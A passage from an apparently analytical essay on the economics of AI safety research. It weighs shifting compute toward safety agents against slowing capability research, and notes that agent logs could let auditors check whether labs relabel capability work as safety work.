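Other safety work needs time, because researchers may have to wait to see how a model behaves over months of use, or how the public and governments respond to it. In Gan's formula, half of learning needs no dedicated compute. If the true figure were 90 percent, raising safety's share from 5 to 20 percent would speed up learning by 10 percent instead of 50. Slowing capability research would then be a better way to gain safety than taking compute from customers, since it would give all kinds of learning more time.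 This is a strong reason not to treat running many safety agents as a substitute for slowing capability research.

Agents also make it easier to relabel capability work as safety research, because a company can change the agents' instructions without hiring or moving anyone. But agents leave detailed records, and an auditor with enough access could use other AI models to read them.

The models are also less informative about the division of labor than their results may suggest, because developers in Fudenberg and Koh's models and in Gan's don't choose their own safety effort. Jensen and colleagues do predict how competitors divide their compute, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but developers in both models choose only once, so the models leave out the main advantage of automated labor, which is that a developer can reassign it a week later, after seeing what its rivals and its own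 AI systems have done.
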